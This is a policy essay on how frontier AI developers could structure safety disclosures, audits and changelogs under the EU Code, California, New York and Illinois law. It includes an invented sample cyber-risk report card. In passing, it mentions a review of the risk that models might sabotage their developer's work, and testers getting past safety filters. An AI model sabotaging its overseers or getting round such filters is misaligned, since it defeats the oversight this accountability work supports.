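To write such a document, a company has to know which passages meet which law's requirements. A crosswalk is a text or table that matches one set of requirements to another. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a crosswalk in the form of a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer. Colours show whether METR derived a passage from the EU's Code of Practice or AI Act, from SB 53, or from neither, and footnotes cite the clauses. METR released it into the public domain, so any company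 can copy it.

The passage on protecting model weights, for example, follows the Code, and a footnote points to the SB 53 clause on the same subject, so a company can write that passage once. The section on quarterly reports about internal use comes from SB 53, so the drafter knows it is there because of California. Some of the marking depends on METR's interpretation. The Code requires a "high-level description" of how a company assesses and reduces risk, and METR takes this to cover five of the Code's commitments.

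METR's template does not cover New York or Illinois. Those states copied California's list of framework topics, so most of the SB 53 references carry over, but the incident deadlines do not. The template's 10-day deadline for reporting a death, for example, can be a week longer than either state allows.

A crosswalk also shows only that a passage addresses a subject, not that it satisfies the law. METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons starts at weapons that could kill more than 100 people, while SB 53 counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The template sets no tier for radiological or nuclear weapons, which both laws cover. METR expects radiological weapons to kill relatively few people and doubts that AI could overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. These arguments are reasonable, but a company that copied the template would still have to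 explain to California how it assesses those risks. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either regime.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) is a table with the Code's measures down the side and eight companies across the top. This layout is useful for comparing companies, whereas METR's version is useful for drafting a framework. Both kinds need updating. For example, the institute's table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

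### One text with two layers

The public report is less likely to diverge from the confidential one if it is the same text with passages removed. Both should keep the same paragraph numbers, so that an official who reads paragraph 31 in full can see what appears in its place in the public version.

The company's control over what to remove is the weak point, because the state laws don't require it to send the state the removed text. As a check, under METR's template, the developer shows all redacted text to an independent expert, who comments on whether the redactions are appropriate. METR based this on a 2025 review in which Anthropic let it read everything cut from a public report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. If the expert's comments are public, readers learn something they couldn't find out themselves, such as that the expert would have published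 two of the eleven redacted passages.

A company might also write less in the confidential layer because it fears a leak or a lawsuit. The two layers would then agree because both contained little detail. Specific requirements, such as the Code's five random samples from each evaluation, guard against this better than a general duty to be candid.

### Fixed fields for test results

A test's name and a score often leave out too much for a fair comparison. Reuel and colleagues trace an example claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test. They find that the score is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the test, in a collection of results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another company could report a score on a different part of a different version under the same name.

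Fixed fields would require each developer to report the same details about a test: the exact version, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power the model had, whether its safeguards were on, who ran the test, and the margin of error. A company can still fill a field marked "safeguards" with boilerplate such as "industry-standard protections", but this is harder to do when the field requires a number, a date or a name. Such fields should also accept "not measured" with a reason, because a company that has to enter a number will produce one even if it is meaningless.

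A regulator should specify what developers must record but let them change the test. Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so if every developer had to report results on that test, they would soon all report the same score. When a developer changes a test, it can run the old and new versions once on the same model so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

Forms also take work to fill in. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted documentation that staff must complete by hand, partly because it repeats information in the system card. Their software instead collects the fields from existing records, accepts incomplete entries, and displays the same record in one view for researchers and another for policy readers. Developers will need something similar anyway, because Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries from 2027.

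### A sample entry for cyberattack risk

Here is how the hypothetical company releasing a model in February 2027 might report its cyberattack risk. The figures are invented, but the tiers are METR's. A model reaches Tier 1 if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, and Tier 2 if it does so on challenges that take 40 hours.

| Field | Entry | Answers a state requirement? | Answers an EU requirement? |
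|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Below Tier 1. The model cannot run a damaging attack alone, but it makes skilled attackers faster. | Yes | Yes |
| Main result | The model succeeds half the time on challenges that take an expert 5 hours (95% interval: 3.6 to 6.9). The previous model's figure was 2.8 hours. | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | 60 private challenges, ten attempts at each; coding tools; no internet; safeguards off; $200 of computing per attempt | No | Yes |
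| Help to human attackers | Twenty professionals attacked a practice network. The ten with the model took a median of 9 hours and the ten without it took 15. | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | A named laboratory repeated 20 of the challenges over 12 days and estimated 5.5 hours. | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on the released version | Filters stop unverified users from writing exploits. Outside testers got past them in 6 of 400 attempts. | Yes | Yes |
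| Conclusion under state law | No catastrophic risk found from cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No |
| Conclusion under the EU Code | Systemic risk from help to attackers, acceptable with these safeguards | No | Yes |
| What would change the judgement | A later estimate above 7 hours, or a confirmed attack in which the model worked unaided for a day | No | Yes |
| Confidential: internal use | Since 4 January, 60 staff have used the model with its cyber safeguards off, on monitored computers. | Yes, in the separate internal-use summary | Yes |
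| Confidential: evidence | Five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test; the six prompts that beat the filters | No | Yes |

California, New York and Illinois share a column because their lists of required items match. "Yes" means the field supplies something the law requires, but a regulator might still want more detail. The public card would contain the first nine rows, although state law requires only five of them.

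A reader who saw only "below Tier 1" would miss how close the model is to the threshold. The main result rose from 2.8 to 5 hours in one generation. If the next model improves by the same factor, it will reach about 9 hours and cross into Tier 1. The entry also puts the two legal conclusions side by side, so readers won't assume that one of them is false.

The entry would not show whether the 60 challenges resemble real attacks. A company that wanted a low score could choose challenges that its model was bad at, and every field would still be accurate. The outside laboratory should therefore choose some of the challenges.

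### A list of every changed commitment

When a company revises its framework, readers need to know which promises changed and in which direction. For each changed commitment, a list should give the old wording, the new wording, the direction and the reason. Zhu's study of revisions supplies usable labels: strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or moved to another document. Microsoft's vague entry about its "update cadence" would become:

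| Old | New | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss improvements to the framework at least every six months | At least every twelve months | Weakened | To match regulatory obligations |

Companies will dispute what counts as a material change, so a regulator should publish rules in advance. Under one of Zhu's rules, if a framework promises tests for risks "including" cyberattacks and biological weapons, dropping either one is a material change. Dropping one is not material if the framework introduced them with "for example", because the promise didn't depend on them.

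Companies should publish both a list of changes and a redline, because a list can leave changes out and an important change can be hard to find in a redline with hundreds of trivial ones. The November 2025 version of METR's template, for instance, added the 40-hour cyber tier, but the changelog does not mention it. Readers could find the new tier in the line-by-line comparison that METR also linked to. The template is only an example, so nobody was relying on its promises, but the omission shows how easily a conscientious writer can miss a change. A long list should put weakened and removed commitments first.

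None of this works if the old versions disappear. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, and could not retrieve three versions known to exist. Companies should keep every version online at a fixed address. They could also publish a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Readers could then tell if a file had been replaced without a change to its version number.

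Requiring companies to list every commitment they weaken or drop would give them another reason to promise little. The requirement is probably still worthwhile, because a promise that a company can quietly drop is of little use to readers.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

A well-organised document lets readers compare a company's claims, but they mostly cannot tell whether the claims are true. Illinois will require annual audits by an outsider starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

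The Illinois General Assembly's text has the auditor examine the developer, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls these audits of AI models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would have to check some of the system card's claims against the evidence.

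The audit leaves out a good deal:

- **Whether the framework is good enough.** The audits will confirm that companies meet "their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made a similar complaint about California's law, under which a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. An auditor could find that such a company complied perfectly.
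- **Whether the model is safe.** The law does not tell the auditor to run any tests on it.
- **Whether the company reported its incidents.** Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations, but the text limits it to one section, and the incident deadlines are in another. The auditor would still check whether the company followed its framework's own procedures for handling incidents.

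The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Once the company receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the company may still apply the redactions if officials ask for access. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full findings, and the company can forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying documents.

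### Why an auditor needs the old versions

An auditor can follow the Illinois law and still miss a company's retreat from its promises. Suppose these events take place in 2028:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The framework promises that outside evaluators will test every new model for cyberattack ability. |
| 10 February | The company releases Model A without an outside test. |
| 1 March | The company changes the promise to testing "where appropriate" and publishes a justification. |
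| 20 April | The company releases Model B without an outside test. |
| December | The auditor examines the year. |

An auditor who reads only the framework in force in December could find both releases acceptable. An auditor who applies the version in force on each release date will find that the release of Model A broke a promise, but could still find no problem with the release of Model B, which may have complied with the framework at the time. The public would not learn from the audit that outside testing had become optional.

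The auditor also needs to compare the versions. The law allows this by giving the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but does not require it. Illinois could ask auditors to state in the audit report that they checked each release against the framework in force on the day of release, and to give an opinion on whether the company's list of changes was complete. The opinion would take little extra work if the company had kept its old versions and published redlines.

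### One audit for several states

California does not require audits, but it has begun to decide who is qualified to conduct them. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state to adopt such a framework, alongside Connecticut and Virginia.

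GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes it voluntary for developers to hire one of these organisations and gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. A developer might still hire one because, if someone sues over harm from the model, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case.

SB 813 also tells the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept audits that companies commissioned for similar requirements. That makes it possible to design one audit for several states:

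1. The developer hires an auditor that meets both California's criteria and Illinois's rules on independence, which are already similar.
2. The auditor examines the framework that the developer uses in all three states, including every version in force that year.
3. The report gives the findings on shared duties once, with a short annex for each state. New York's annex would check whether the framework describes its methods "in detail", as that state's law requires.
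4. The developer sends the same report to all three states.

Even without such an arrangement, Illinois's audits will be useful in other states. If an auditor finds that a developer failed to follow the framework it uses in all three states, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the published report and start their own cases. A developer could limit this by writing a separate framework for Illinois, but the other states would then have good reason to ask for an explanation.

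Everyone who relies on the same auditor shares its blind spots. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will presumably want the work again next year. States could reduce both problems by making developers change auditors every few years, if there are enough auditors. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment if officials are to verify what companies tell them. The later jobs of the report's contributors suggest that the pool of experts is small. Since working on it, one author has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

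### How a regulator could tell whether disclosure informs

A regulator that adopted this design would need evidence that it helped readers. Four measures would help provide that evidence, but each could mislead if used alone.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found | Compare all of a developer's documents and count unexplained disagreements about the same fact | A more thorough search finds more |
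| Time to find a key fact | Give readers questions and record both speed and accuracy | Companies can prepare for known questions |
| Use in decisions | Ask regulators and customers which passage led them to act | A disclosure can work by deterring bad conduct, which leaves no trace |
| Share of changes listed | Compare the company's list with an independent comparison of the two versions | A company can score 100% while openly abandoning its promises |

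AI models can do the initial search for contradictions, but a person has to decide which ones matter. Even careful writers make contradictions that wouldn't affect anyone's decision. METR's template gives its latest update as 18 November 2025 on the cover and 26 November in the changelog, and *Evaluation Cards* mentions ten interviews in its summary and twelve in the main text. A regulator should count contradictions that could affect a decision, such as two ratings for one risk, separately from minor ones like these, and use the same method for every developer each year.

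For the second measure, the regulator could recruit a few dozen auditors, business customers and journalists and ask them questions such as "Did anyone outside the company test the version on sale?" and "Which promises did the company weaken this year?" A new format that lets readers answer in one minute instead of four is worse if they get half the answers wrong. Some of the readers should use AI assistants, as many would in practice. The regulator should keep a few questions the same every year to show the trend and change the others so that companies cannot tailor their cards to them.

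Whether people use a disclosure to make decisions is the most important thing to measure and the hardest. People tend to exaggerate how much they read, so a survey should ask them to point to the passage that influenced them. Regulators can record which disclosure, if any, led to each inquiry. Anthropic's reversal in June 2026, after customers objected to a hidden restriction, would count as a clear case of a disclosure influencing a decision.

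The share of changes listed is 100% minus Zhu's strict rate of silence. Across the eight revisions for which Zhu could calculate that rate, the combined share of changes listed was 36%, which gives regulators a rough baseline.

Illinois could start publishing these figures without a new law. Its emergency management agency must produce its first annual report by January 2029, and the report can include any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with recommended changes to the law. The agency should collect the first round of figures before it changes any format, so that it has a baseline for later results. It could also use the figures to decide which fields to remove. If readers haven't used a field in any decision for three years, and no auditor or investigator can explain why they might need it, the agency should recommend dropping it.
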